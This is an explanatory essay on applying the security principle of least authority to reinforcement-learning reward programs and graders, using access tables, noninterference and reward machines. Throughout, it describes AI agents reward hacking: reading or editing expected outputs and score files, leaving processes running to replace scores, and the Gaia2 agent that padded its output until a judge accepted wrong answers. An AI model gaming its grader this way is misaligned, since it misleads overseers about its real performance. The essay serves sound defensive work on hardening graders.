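# Least authority for reward programs: what a reward may read and write, and what the agent may reach

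## Reward programs and the security principle of least authority

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The reward program is the code that computes this number from the agent's situation or its work. Least authority is a computer security principle that gives each part of a system only the access its job requires. For a reward program, the principle raises three questions: which variables the program may read, what it may change apart from returning its number, and whether the agent can reach the program's code, its inputs or the answers it checks against. These questions matter because agents in training often find ways to score well without doing the task, and some of those ways depend on access the task doesn't require.

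### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

The standard formal model cuts time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The next state depends, with some probability, on the current state and that action alone, and each state comes with a reward. The agent tries to make the expected sum of its rewards as large as possible. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The state covers where everything on the grid is, the actions are the agent's moves, and the reward at time $t$ depends on what lies in a marked goal area:

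$$R_t = \#\text{diamonds in goal area} - \#\text{rocks in goal area}$$

A single diamond in the goal area gives a reward of 1 at every step it stays there, but a rock beside the diamond brings the reward back to 0. An agent that learns well should therefore bring diamonds to the area and leave the rocks alone.

In theory the reward is a function of the state, but in a working system a program running on a nearby computer typically computes it, as Everitt and colleagues note. The program can't read the state directly, so it uses data from a sensor, a log or a file. Its users may also want a way to update it later. When the agent is a language model, the task might be a coding problem and the actions might be terminal commands. The reward program is then often a grader, which scores the finished attempt by running tests on the submitted code, comparing an answer with a stored one, or using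 a second language model to judge the attempt. Papers on this kind of training mostly call the grader a verifier.

The observed reward, which the agent receives, may differ from the intended reward, which it would receive if the reward measured exactly what the designer wants. Everitt and colleagues write both as $R(S_t;\Theta)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta$ is the settings of the reward function, so the running function and the intended one differ only in the value of $\Theta$. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives two examples of the gap: a grader that runs only the tests the agent can see, and a grader that accepts printed output as evidence of correctness. Either can give full marks to code that does not implement the requested function.

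Reward hacking is high observed reward without the intended result. It covers any route to unearned reward, including exploiting a test suite that is merely too weak, so it is broader than reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the machinery that produces the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as trained reward rising over the course of training while the true objective falls. Researchers can rarely observe this directly, because they can't compute the intended reward of a single attempt. If they could, they would train on it. Instead, they infer hacking from held-out tests or anecdotes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using tasks that have an exact grader. A four-billion-parameter model was trained against deliberately degraded graders while the exact grader scored every attempt in parallel. Compared with training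 on the exact grader, training on one of the degraded graders lowered true reward in every replication run, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them.

Benchmark tasks commonly have flaws that an agent could exploit. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for terminal agents. Three frontier models were told to look for reward hacks without seeing the graders' source code. They found hacks in 409 tasks (22%), according to a language-model judge whose verdicts humans audited. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found hacks in 47 of 89 tasks. Because the models were told to look for hacks, the audit does not show how often a model would exploit such flaws unprompted.

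### From least privilege to least authority

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information. One of these, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." They argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interaction among privileged programs, which leaves fewer openings for improper use, and if someone does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit. They cite the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example of the principle.

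Two of the other seven principles bear closely on this one. Fail-safe defaults means that a program starts with no access and the designer has to argue for each grant. If the designer forgets a grant, the program fails and somebody notices quickly, whereas if the designer forgets a prohibition, the program keeps working and perhaps nobody notices. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection mechanism small enough that people can inspect it line by line. Saltzer and Schroeder call all eight principles warnings rather than absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should check whether the trouble is real.

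The word "privilege" is ambiguous, and *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do to the things it can access directly. Authority is every effect it can cause, including effects it causes through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read the Unix file `/etc/passwd` and Bob does not, but Alice may talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text. Bob then has authority to read the file, although no list of permissions shows it. Similarly, a reward program that cannot open the answer key has authority to read it if it can query a helper process that returns the key's contents.

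A program can also have permission without authority. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob the use of a third program, Carol, and be able to end the loan later. She creates a small program that forwards Bob's messages to Carol, gives Bob access to it, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. After she uses the switch, Bob still has permission to use the forwarder, but he can no longer reach Carol through it. A list of everyone with permission to access Carol would have omitted Bob even during the loan, because he only had permission to use the forwarder.

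So a map of permissions gives only a rough bound on authority. Miller and Shapiro explain that from the map alone, one can tell only that a program could never affect another or that it might. A tighter answer also requires knowing how the programs in between behave. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority, and they argue that security depends on authority. Their example is the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game to one file. On an ordinary operating system, it runs with all of its user's authority and could go through the user's email without breaking any of the system's rules.

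### Object capabilities and ambient authority

One way of building software comes close to giving least authority by construction. In the object-capability model a program consists of objects, each of which is some code together with references to other objects. A reference does two jobs at once: it picks out an object and it grants the use of that object. An object can affect anything outside itself only by sending a message along a reference it holds, and a message may carry further references. This leaves four ways to come by a reference:

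- Initial conditions: when the system starts, some objects already hold references to others.
- Parenthood: an object that creates another gets the first and, at that moment, only reference to it.
- Endowment: the creator can hand the new object some of the references that it holds itself, and the newcomer starts with those and nothing else.
- Introduction: an object that holds references to both B and C can send B a message that contains the reference to C.

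These rules imply that an object cannot access another object without a reference to it. Two groups of objects with no chain of references between them will therefore stay separate permanently, which Miller and Shapiro put as "only connectivity begets connectivity." Joining the groups would require sending a reference from one to the other, but a message can only be sent along an existing reference.

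The argument holds only in programming languages that prevent programs from forging references or communicating without them. C++ lets a program forge a reference by turning an arbitrary integer into a pointer. Java has global variables that any two objects can use to communicate without holding references to each other. Two further limits matter for protecting an answer key this way. The model treats plain data as knowledge and does not control it by permission, so a program that can work out the right number has it. Miller and Shapiro also leave covert channels out of their analysis. These channels leak information through means that no reference represents, such as timing.

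The rules also make it possible to run somebody else's code safely. In another of their examples, Max sells a calculator program to Cassie, who does not trust him. She accepts only the code, which is data and carries no references. A trusted component, the loader, combines the code with the references Cassie chooses. The running calculator can use only those references, whatever Max wrote into it. A grader that has to execute an agent's submitted program is in much the same position as Cassie.

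Most computers rely on ambient authority, the term *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. When a Unix program opens a file, it passes the operating system the file's name but no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. The program has no way to specify on whose behalf it is making the request.

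Two Unix commands that copy a file show the difference. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes `cp` two strings. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name, and even its least authority covers everything the user can read and write. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are handles to open files. `cat` makes the same copy but needs no file system access beyond those two handles, although on an ordinary system it still gets the rest of the user's access. Miller and Shapiro conclude that capability systems differ from current ones mainly by eliminating the first style, since the second is already widely used.

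### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what ambient authority can do to a program with no bug in it. Hardy calls the account a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The engineers gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX so that it could update STAT, a file that recorded how often customers used each language feature. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output.

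The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging text.

Hardy considers several obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse BILL by name, but someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file was added. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who runs it and the company that licensed it, with no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare first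 added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file were also growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The compiler violated least privilege because it needed access to one file and got access to a directory. A licence for STAT alone would have protected BILL, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and overwritten the statistics through a permission the compiler needed. Hardy remarks in a parenthesis that the statistics file needs protection too. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, receives another from the customer for the debugging output, and writes to each file through the corresponding capability. A customer who cannot open STAT has no capability for it to hand over. University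 of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a Unix version in which a small launcher program with limited access opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open descriptor.

Miller and colleagues point out that a program that uses capabilities can still be a confused deputy if it tries all of them whenever it needs access to something, because it has lost track of what each one was for.

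*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats any AI agent that acts for a chain of other parties as a potential confused deputy. A grader can be one too. If it runs the agent's submitted code under its own account, and that account can write the file of test results, the submission can write the results without the grader violating its permissions.

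### From security to reward programs

Researchers have already applied least privilege in machine learning, usually to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it as a first principle for AI agents and asks developers to tie an agent's permissions to its current task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains agents to follow the principle with a reward that falls when the agent uses more access than the task requires. *No More, No Less* (2026) applies the principle inside a language model, treating the internal computations the model can reach as its privileges. None of these restricts the reward program, and no published text appears to propose that outright, so the idea has to be assembled from separate literatures on access control and reward hacking.

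Engineering practice comes closer to the principle of least authority than theory does. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model across many task environments, reports one class of flaw in which the agent could recover the solution from mounted files, version history or the network, or in which the grader relied on files that could be changed. The remedies, which were least-authority measures though not named as such, were to add the tests only at submission, rewrite the version history and restrict outgoing network traffic. Fourteen environment repositories needed at least one repair for this class of flaw.

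In one respect a reward program is an easier subject than an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why least privilege is hard to specify for a language model: the model can compute so many different functions that it amounts to all possible programs at once, and nobody can list in advance what it will need. A grader that runs a fixed set of tests is one program with one job. Its author can write the list. (Much of this advantage goes when the grader is itself a language model.)

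The source of the danger also changes. Security engineers plan for accidents and intruders. A reward program, like Hardy's compiler, is not hostile, but training puts pressure on it by sampling many attempts and making the high-scoring ones more likely. An attempt that finds a loophole by chance gets the same reinforcement as a legitimate success, so the agent can learn to exploit the loophole without anyone intending it and without understanding what it found.

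Saltzer and Schroeder argued for line-by-line inspection because ordinary users do not usually try improper access paths, so normal use would not reveal them. In training, however, the agent tries such paths as part of normal use. *Avalon-M1* reports that the agent's attempts, rather than code review, first revealed many classes of flaw, and it calls the model in training "the most thorough auditor."

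Researchers disagree about how much training amplifies such flaws. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In the first, training tolerates errors in the grader. Noise of up to 20% leaves the final result within one point of clean training, and a comparison of leaky with hardened test suites suggests that the base model was already producing the wrong programs seen after training. In the second, training amplifies traces of hacking, and systematic errors can stall learning or make it collapse. The noise result is probably weak evidence about excess access, because an optimizer can't learn to exploit random errors, whereas copying from a readable answer key earns reward every time. The comparison of test suites is harder to dismiss, since a leaky suite is a repeatable flaw. Still, a hack that the base model produced only occasionally may become common once the grader rewards it.

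*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reports that an agent learned to exploit its reward during training. The reward was the benchmark's own grader, which included a language-model judge. In search tasks, where a successful attempt needed only a single write action, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complicated code until the judge passed wrong answers. Least authority would not have prevented this, because the judge had to read the agent's output and the agent used no other channel. The developers fixed the problem by adding a check on the output's style.

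## What a reward program reads and writes, and what the agent can change

The agent in the Gaia2 case got unearned reward through its own output, which the judge had to read. An agent that edits its grader's answer file also gets unearned reward, but through a file it didn't need to access. Telling these cases apart requires defining exactly what a reward program reads and writes, and what the agent can reach.

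### Reading, writing and reach

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) models the state of a computer as a fixed list of named locations whose values can change. For a reward program, these locations include files, settings, running processes and the clock. Let $R(s)$ be the reward the program returns when it runs in state $s$.

The reward program $R$ reads a variable $n$ if there are two states $s$ and $t$ that differ only in $n$ and $R(s) \neq R(t)$. The read set contains every such variable. If the program uses randomness, as a language-model judge often does, we compare the probabilities of each reward in the two states. The two states need not occur in practice. If a file and its backup always match, no two states that occur differ in the file alone, so a definition restricted to those states would imply that a grader using the file reads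 neither copy.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds from Everitt and colleagues, the reward reads the positions of the diamonds, the rocks and the goal area, but not the agent's position. Moving only the agent to another empty cell does not change the reward.

The program writes $n$ if, in at least one state, $n$ ends up with a different value than it would have if the program hadn't run. Temporary files, test reports, altered permissions and processes left running all count as writes, but the returned number does not.

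The agent's reach consists of the variables it can change and the variables it can inspect. The agent can change a variable if, from the same starting state, two different courses of action can give that variable different values. It can inspect a variable if what it observes can depend on the variable's value. Changing and inspecting need separate treatment because an agent that can read an answer key but not edit it can still copy the answers.

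Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for variables that the agent cannot change. They split the state into two parts, $x$ and $e$, and call $x$ exogenous if the probabilities of the next state factor like this:

$$P(e', x' \mid e, x, a) = P(x' \mid x)\, P(e' \mid x, e, a)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action and the primes mark values at the next step. The first factor contains neither $a$ nor $e$. If it contained $e$, the agent could still influence $x$ by changing something in $e$ that affects $x$ one step later.

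### Indirect dependence and declared access

The reward depends indirectly on the agent's position in the grid. The reward does not read the position, but the position determines which rock the agent can push next, which affects later rewards. Similarly, a grader that acts as a confused deputy lets the agent change a score file that the agent itself has no access to.

Dependence can also be hard to see inside a program. *Abstract Certification of Global Non-Interference in Rewriting Logic* (2010) distinguishes explicit flows, in which information passes through a channel, from implicit flows, in which it passes through control structures such as conditionals, loops and exceptions. Suppose a grader returns zero if the agent's log contains the word "skip". The grader never copies any of the log into the score, but the log is in its read set because it can change the score. A time limit also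 puts the clock in the read set.

All of this concerns actual dependence. Declared access is what the system's configuration permits, and it can be much wider: a grader with permission to read the whole disk may use three files. Rushby lists three conditions under which a table of declared access puts a limit on actual behaviour:

- The output of an action depends only on locations that the party taking the action may observe.
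- If the action changes a location, the new value also depends only on locations that the party may observe.
- The action changes only locations that the party may alter.

If these hold, every direct dependence shows up in the table, along with others that may never occur. (The arrows in a causal influence diagram are one-sided in the same way.)

The table of permissions is itself a variable, and it is easy to leave out of the model. Rushby discusses Bell and La Padula's influential earlier security model, which did not count its own access table among the objects it protected. Two of the published rules for changing that table turned out to permit forbidden flows of information. For a grader, file permissions and the list of mounted folders therefore belong in the state, and they are within the agent's reach if it can edit them.

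### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave an exact meaning to the claim that one party cannot affect another. Delete everything the first party did, and the second party still sees the same thing. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands from all the users of a system, let $w_{-G}$ be the same sequence without the commands of group $G$, and let $\mathrm{out}_v(w)$ be what user $v$ sees afterwards. Then $G$ does not interfere with $v$ if, for every possible $w$,

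$$\mathrm{out}_v(w) = \mathrm{out}_v(w_{-G})$$

The definition also works for a set of commands instead of a group of users. Goguen and Meseguer take the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file $F$. If these do not interfere with $v$, nobody can use them to change what $v$ reads from $F$. If $F$ did not exist at the start, $v$ will always find that it doesn't exist, whatever the commands have done since. If $F$ holds the expected outputs and $v$ is the grader, nobody could use these commands to change the answers the grader reads. In another of their examples, the policy lets only a designated security officer change the table of permissions. In training, the officer would be whoever runs the training, and the agent could not grant itself access.

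*Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) treats confidentiality and integrity as two instances of noninterference. In *Wanilla* (2025), which analyses WebAssembly programs, confidentiality means that an attacker cannot learn secrets from public outputs, and integrity means that an attacker cannot alter trusted state by modifying untrusted inputs.

Stopping the agent from editing the tests, the expected outputs or the score protects their integrity. Hiding the expected outputs from the agent protects confidentiality, by keeping the answers from affecting what the agent does. Limiting what the reward program reads protects the integrity of the reward, which should not depend on variables unrelated to the task. Limiting what it writes mostly protects the integrity of everything else on the machine, but it can also protect confidentiality, for example by preventing the grader from leaving a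 test report with the correct answers where the agent can find it.

Strict noninterference is too strong for grading, though. The agent has to affect the score. The expected outputs also have to affect the agent, because the score depends on them and training on the score changes the agent. A designer wants to allow influence only through certain channels, which Rushby calls channel control.

His main example is a device that encrypts network messages. Plain text enters on one side, called Red, and messages leave on the other, called Black. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass because the network has to read it. The policy allows no other route from Red to Black. A rule that Red must not interfere with Black would stop the device from doing its job, while a rule that Red may interfere with Black would also allow unencrypted leaks.

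Goguen and Meseguer proposed a way to express such policies, but Rushby says it was incorrect, as they later recognised. He adopts a repair by Haigh and Young, in which an action on the Red side may affect Black only if an action by the encryption unit or the bypass comes in between. The equivalent rule for grading is that the agent's actions may affect the score only if the grader's check of the submitted work comes in between. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem. Likewise, channel control can ensure that the agent affects the score only through the tests, but not that the tests are good.

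Noninterference is a claim about pairs of runs, so the record of a single run cannot establish it. A designer can change one variable, run the grader again and compare the rewards. Different rewards prove that the grader reads the variable, but matching rewards prove little, since an untried value might have changed the result. For some systems, noninterference can be proved. Unwinding, a technique also from Goguen and Meseguer, reduces the claim about all sequences of commands to conditions on single steps. Barthe reports that the project behind seL4, an operating system kernel, has machine-checked proofs of integrity and of the kind of noninterference that channel control needs.

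A table of permissions is a more realistic tool for most graders. Under one of Rushby's theorems, if one party may alter a location that another may observe, the policy must allow the first to interfere with the second. So if the system enforces the table, comparing the agent's row with the grader's row shows where the agent could directly affect the grader.

### Why the read set and the reach must overlap

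It might seem safest to let the agent change nothing that the reward reads. But then the variables in the read set would take the same values, with the same probabilities, whatever the agent did. Write $x_t$ for those variables at time $t$ and $\pi$ for the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The expected total reward

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(x_t)\Big]$$

would be the same for every policy. All policies would be equally good and there would be nothing to learn.

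Dietterich and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards that are the sum of an exogenous part and a part that the agent can affect. The value of a state, meaning the total reward expected from there under the best policy, then splits into the same two parts. With $h$ steps to go, the exogenous part is

$$V_{exo}(x; h) = m_{exo}(x) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x' \mid x)}\big[V_{exo}(x'; h-1)\big]$$

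where $m_{exo}(x)$ is the average exogenous reward in $x$ and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. No action appears anywhere in the equation. A policy that is optimal for the other part is therefore optimal for the whole, and if the other part is zero, every policy is optimal.

The exogenous part still has a cost, because it makes the reward noisier. In their example, an agent configures a mobile phone network and loses reward for each user with low bandwidth. That number depends heavily on how many customers there are and where they are, and the agent needs many trials to average this out. Their bound on the number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value is proportional to the variance of the total reward. Removing the exogenous part lowers the bound exactly when

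$$\mathrm{Var}(B_x) > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x, B_e)$$

where $B_x$ and $B_e$ are the total exogenous reward and the total of the rest. This holds unless the exogenous reward happens to cancel enough of the variation in the rest.

A reward may still need to read variables that the agent cannot change, because the result covers only exogenous rewards that are added as a separate term. A variable outside the agent's control can be essential if the reward combines it with one that the agent controls. The grid's reward needs the location of the goal area to count the diamonds in it, and a coding grader needs the expected outputs to judge the solution.

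What should be small is the overlap, meaning the variables that the reward reads and the agent can change. If $T$ is the set of variables through which the designer means the agent to do the task, the aim is

$$\text{read set} \cap \text{variables the agent can change} \subseteq T$$

When this holds, the agent can affect the reward only through its work, so any remaining hack must exploit a weakness in how the reward program judges that work. Otherwise, the agent may be able to tamper. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent improperly influences the reward program or the process that updates it. In reward-input tampering, the agent improperly influences the information the program gets about the world.

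The designer has to decide what belongs in $T$, which isn't always obvious. If the task is to repair a project's broken test configuration, the agent needs to edit that configuration, so the grader should run its own tests from a separate copy.

### A grader with 20 tests

Suppose an agent has to write a program, and the grader runs the program on 20 inputs, compares each output with a stored expected output and returns the share that match within a time limit:

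$$R = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{output}_i = \text{expected}_i \text{ within the time limit}\big]$$

Each test is worth 0.05, so a program that passes 17 of them gets 0.85. Seven variables matter here: the solution file, the tests, the expected outputs, the runner configuration (the settings for which tests run and how), the clock, the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model writes before it answers or acts) and the score file.

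A common arrangement runs the agent and the reward program in one container, a partly isolated environment on a shared machine. Harbor's *Task Structure* documentation describes one version. Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks, copies the tests into the agent's container at run time. A test script then writes the score to a file in that container, and the agent can store its logs in a neighbouring folder. A task can, but need not, specify different user accounts for the agent and the grader.

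The first table assumes that the reward program and the agent both run as the administrator, and that the log folder contains the chain of thought. It also counts anything the agent's submitted code can do during grading as something the agent can do. Neither one can set the clock, because containers don't normally allow it.

| Shared container | Solution file | Tests | Expected outputs | Runner configuration | Clock | Chain of thought | Score file |
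|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | read | read, write | read, write |
| Grader | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | read | read, write | read, write |

The table contains 26 of the 28 possible grants, counting reading and writing separately. The agent may write six of the seven variables, and the grader may read the same six. This grader actually reads only four of them: the solution file, the tests, the expected outputs and the runner configuration. It never opens the chain of thought, and it overwrites the score file without reading it. Of the four it reads, only the solution file is meant to let the agent influence the score. The score file is still a risk because Harbor reads it after the test script has finished, so a process that the agent left running could replace the score.

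Under least authority, the agent and the grader both start with no access and are given only what they need. The agent needs to read and write its solution and its own reasoning, and to read the clock to check that its program is fast enough. The grader needs to read the solution, the tests, the expected outputs, the configuration and the clock, and to write a score.

| Least authority | Solution file | Tests | Expected outputs | Runner configuration | Clock | Chain of thought | Score file |
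|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | none | none | none | read | read, write | none |
| Grader | read | read | read | read | read | none | write |

The change removes fifteen grants, eight from the agent and seven from the grader, and leaves eleven. The grader can now write only the number it returns, so none of these seven variables is in its write set. The overlap is now only the solution file.

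The count is not very informative, because merging the tests and expected outputs into one column would reduce it from fifteen to twelve without changing anyone's access. The grants also differ a lot in importance. An agent with write access to the expected outputs can get full marks for a wrong program, whereas the grader's write access to the chain of thought gives the agent nothing directly.

The second table also lists only permissions, and the agent's authority would be greater if the grader were a confused deputy. *OS isolation*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes a homework grader that becomes one as soon as its test runner imports a student's file, and the student's code can then rewrite the tests. If the grader in the second table imported the agent's code in the same way, that code could not rewrite the test file on disk, but it would gain four grants from the grader's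 row: reading the tests, the expected outputs and the configuration, and writing the score. It could probably also alter the comparison in the grader's memory. To avoid this, the grader can run the solution as a separate process with its own short list of grants, pass it one input at a time and compare the outputs itself.

The slides give such a list for running untrusted code. The code may read the submission and write to 2 GiB of fresh scratch space. It gets no network connection, at most 1 GiB of memory and 128 processes, and ten minutes to finish. Everything else is denied by default. According to the slides, the security comes from this list and not from the use of a container, since the same container software can also start a program with the host's whole disk attached.

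Harbor can also grade in a separate sandbox that receives only the files the task has declared, which is close to the arrangement in the second table. The grader then can't examine anything else, such as a process that was running in the agent's container, so a task that asks for a working web server would need some way to record the server's behaviour in a file. In Prime Intellect's software for running Harbor tasks, separate grading begins only after the agent's main container has stopped, which should also end any processes left running there.

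Even with all of this in place, the score can still leak information about the expected outputs. It has 21 possible values, so each score can reveal up to $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits about the hidden tests, and this information can accumulate over the many attempts used in training. Preventing the leak entirely would require a score that doesn't depend on the expected outputs, so the grader could no longer use them to tell a correct program from a wrong one.

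## Limiting which variables the reward may read

Under least authority, the grader with 20 tests can still read five variables but can no longer read the chain of thought or the score file. That list was easy to write because it is clear what a test runner has to read. For most rewards, someone has to work out which variables to allow, and they may allow too few or too many.

### Why a short list might help

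Three arguments support letting the reward read only a few variables, though each holds only under certain conditions. Every variable the reward reads gives the agent another way to raise its score without doing the task. A short list of variables is also easier for people to review. And if the list is declared, they can see when a later edit adds to it.

Whether an extra variable creates a loophole depends first on whether the agent can change it. Suppose the grader goes from 20 hidden tests to 200. The agent can't change the added tests or their expected outputs, and a program that works on only a few inputs is now less likely to get a high score, so reading more variables makes this reward harder to exploit.

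For variables the agent can change, it matters how the reward combines them. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be two conditions, such as "the gripper is near the block" and "the block is off the table". A reward can pay for each one separately or only for both together:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \mathbf{1}[c_1] + \mathbf{1}[c_2] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{both}} = \mathbf{1}[c_1 \wedge c_2]$$

Under $R_{\text{sum}}$, an agent that can fake $c_2$ earns 1 whatever happens to $c_1$, so adding the second condition gives the agent another way to earn reward. Under $R_{\text{both}}$, adding $c_2$ can only shrink the set of outcomes that earn reward. The claim about loopholes therefore mostly holds for rewards that add up separate terms, but it is mostly wrong for rewards that require several conditions at once.

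The case that limiting a reward's inputs makes it easier to review is stronger. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents simulated tasks for two robot hands, including one in which the hands stack two blocks. The agent observes 428 numbers, but the reward uses only the distances from the hands to the blocks and from the blocks to their targets, so it is determined by six positions, or 18 coordinates. A reviewer considering every pair of inputs would have 153 pairs to check, compared with 91,378 for the full observation.

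A short list of readable variables restricts the reward very little if one of them can hold anything. A language-model judge may read only one variable, the transcript, but the agent may have written nearly all of it, possibly including its chain of thought. The reviewer needs to know what each variable contains and how the system computes it.

A declared list of the variables a reward reads shows later additions only if the program can't read anything else. If the reward function takes each variable as a separate argument, an edit that makes it read another one has to change the function's first line, where a reviewer will probably notice. If the function takes the whole simulator as one argument, the same edit changes only the body, where it is easier to miss. The code that computes a listed variable can also change without changing the list. For example, if an engineer switches the code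 behind "the object is in the gripper" from a pressure sensor to a camera, the reward now depends on the camera image, but the list stays the same.

### Labelling functions

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) puts a narrow interface between the environment and the reward. It defines a reward as a small finite-state machine that changes state when certain events happen. Its aim is to speed up learning by showing the agent the structure of its reward. The paper doesn't address security, but the interface is still a good model of a restricted read set.

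The designer first picks a set $\mathcal{P}$ of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. A labelling function then reports which of them are true:

$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$$

Its input is a state, an action and the state that follows. Its output is a subset of $\mathcal{P}$, containing exactly the propositions that are true. (The notation $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ means the set of all such subsets.) In what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine, the reward depends only on that subset and on the machine's own current state, $u$:

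$$\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

Their running example is an office laid out as a grid, where an agent picks up coffee by stepping on one cell and delivers it by stepping on another. A basic version of the task needs only two propositions: "coffee", true when the agent is at the coffee machine, and "office", true when it is at the office. The reward machine starts in state $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ once the agent has coffee.

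| True propositions | In $u_0$ (no coffee yet) | In $u_1$ (has coffee) |
|---|---|---|
| none | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| coffee | move to $u_1$, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| office | stay, reward 0 | finish, reward 1 |
| coffee and office | move to $u_1$, reward 0 | finish, reward 1 |

The last row never occurs if the two cells are in different places. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it collects coffee before going to the office, and nothing if it walks straight there. The machine receives two bits at each step, so anything else in the building can affect the reward only by changing one of those bits. The machine's state adds a little memory, so the reward can depend on the order of events without reading the whole history.

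The restriction applies only to the machine, since the labelling function's type allows it to read everything. The read set of the whole reward program still includes the agent's position, because $L$ uses the position to decide whether "office" is true. The designer has moved the broad access into $L$, which now needs the careful review. In the general form of a reward machine, even the machine is unrestricted, because each machine state outputs a full reward function over environment states and actions. A general machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the current step.

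Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the detectors behind $L$ work perfectly, which they admit is unrealistic for many real problems. In the coffee example, one false report of "coffee" puts the machine in $u_1$, where it stays until the agent reaches the office and collects the reward without delivering coffee. An agent that could cause this false report could tamper with the reward's input, however few propositions the reward reads.

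The labelling function must also preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and when the task ends, according to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026). Toro Icarte and colleagues include a third proposition in their version of the office, which is true when the agent steps on a decoration and breaks it. Breaking one ends the task with no reward. With only the other two propositions, no choice of $\delta_r$ could distinguish a careful delivery from a destructive one that reached the coffee and the office at the same steps, because the machine would receive identical labels for both.

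### Reward code with access to the whole simulator

Reward code for simulated robots is often written with every variable available. In *Eureka* (2023), the language model GPT-4 wrote reward programs for 29 simulated tasks. Its prompt contained the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables. The only rule about access was that a reward's inputs must be attributes of the environment that already exist in the code. An example program for turning an object in a robot hand takes five inputs: the object's rotation, the target rotation, the object's angular velocity, its position, and the positions of the fingertips. The resulting program can therefore have a short, explicit input list even when GPT-4 could choose from all the variables.

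Nobody has to justify the list of variables a reward program reads. For each task, *Eureka* made five search runs of five rounds with 16 candidates each, for a total of 400 reward programs. The search ranked them by a separate measure of task success and did not penalize reading more variables. Revisions could also add new terms, such as a penalty on angular velocity. A person could check 400 input lists with a simple script, but checking 400 program bodies would be much harder.

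Rewards generated with free choice of variables matched or beat human experts' rewards in task success on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of 20 from another. L2R, a rival method in which the model could only fill in templates and call a fixed set of reward functions, did much worse on the more complicated robots. This is some evidence that restrictions reduce task success. It's hard to say how much of the gap comes from restricting variables, though, because the templates also restricted what the reward could do with them.

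Another finding in *Eureka* is more favourable to short input lists. When the search started from a human-written reward, it did better than either the human reward or the ordinary search, even where the human reward was poor. The paper's tentative explanation is that people are good at naming the relevant variables but worse at turning them into a reward. If so, a person could write the input list and a model could write the reward code, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

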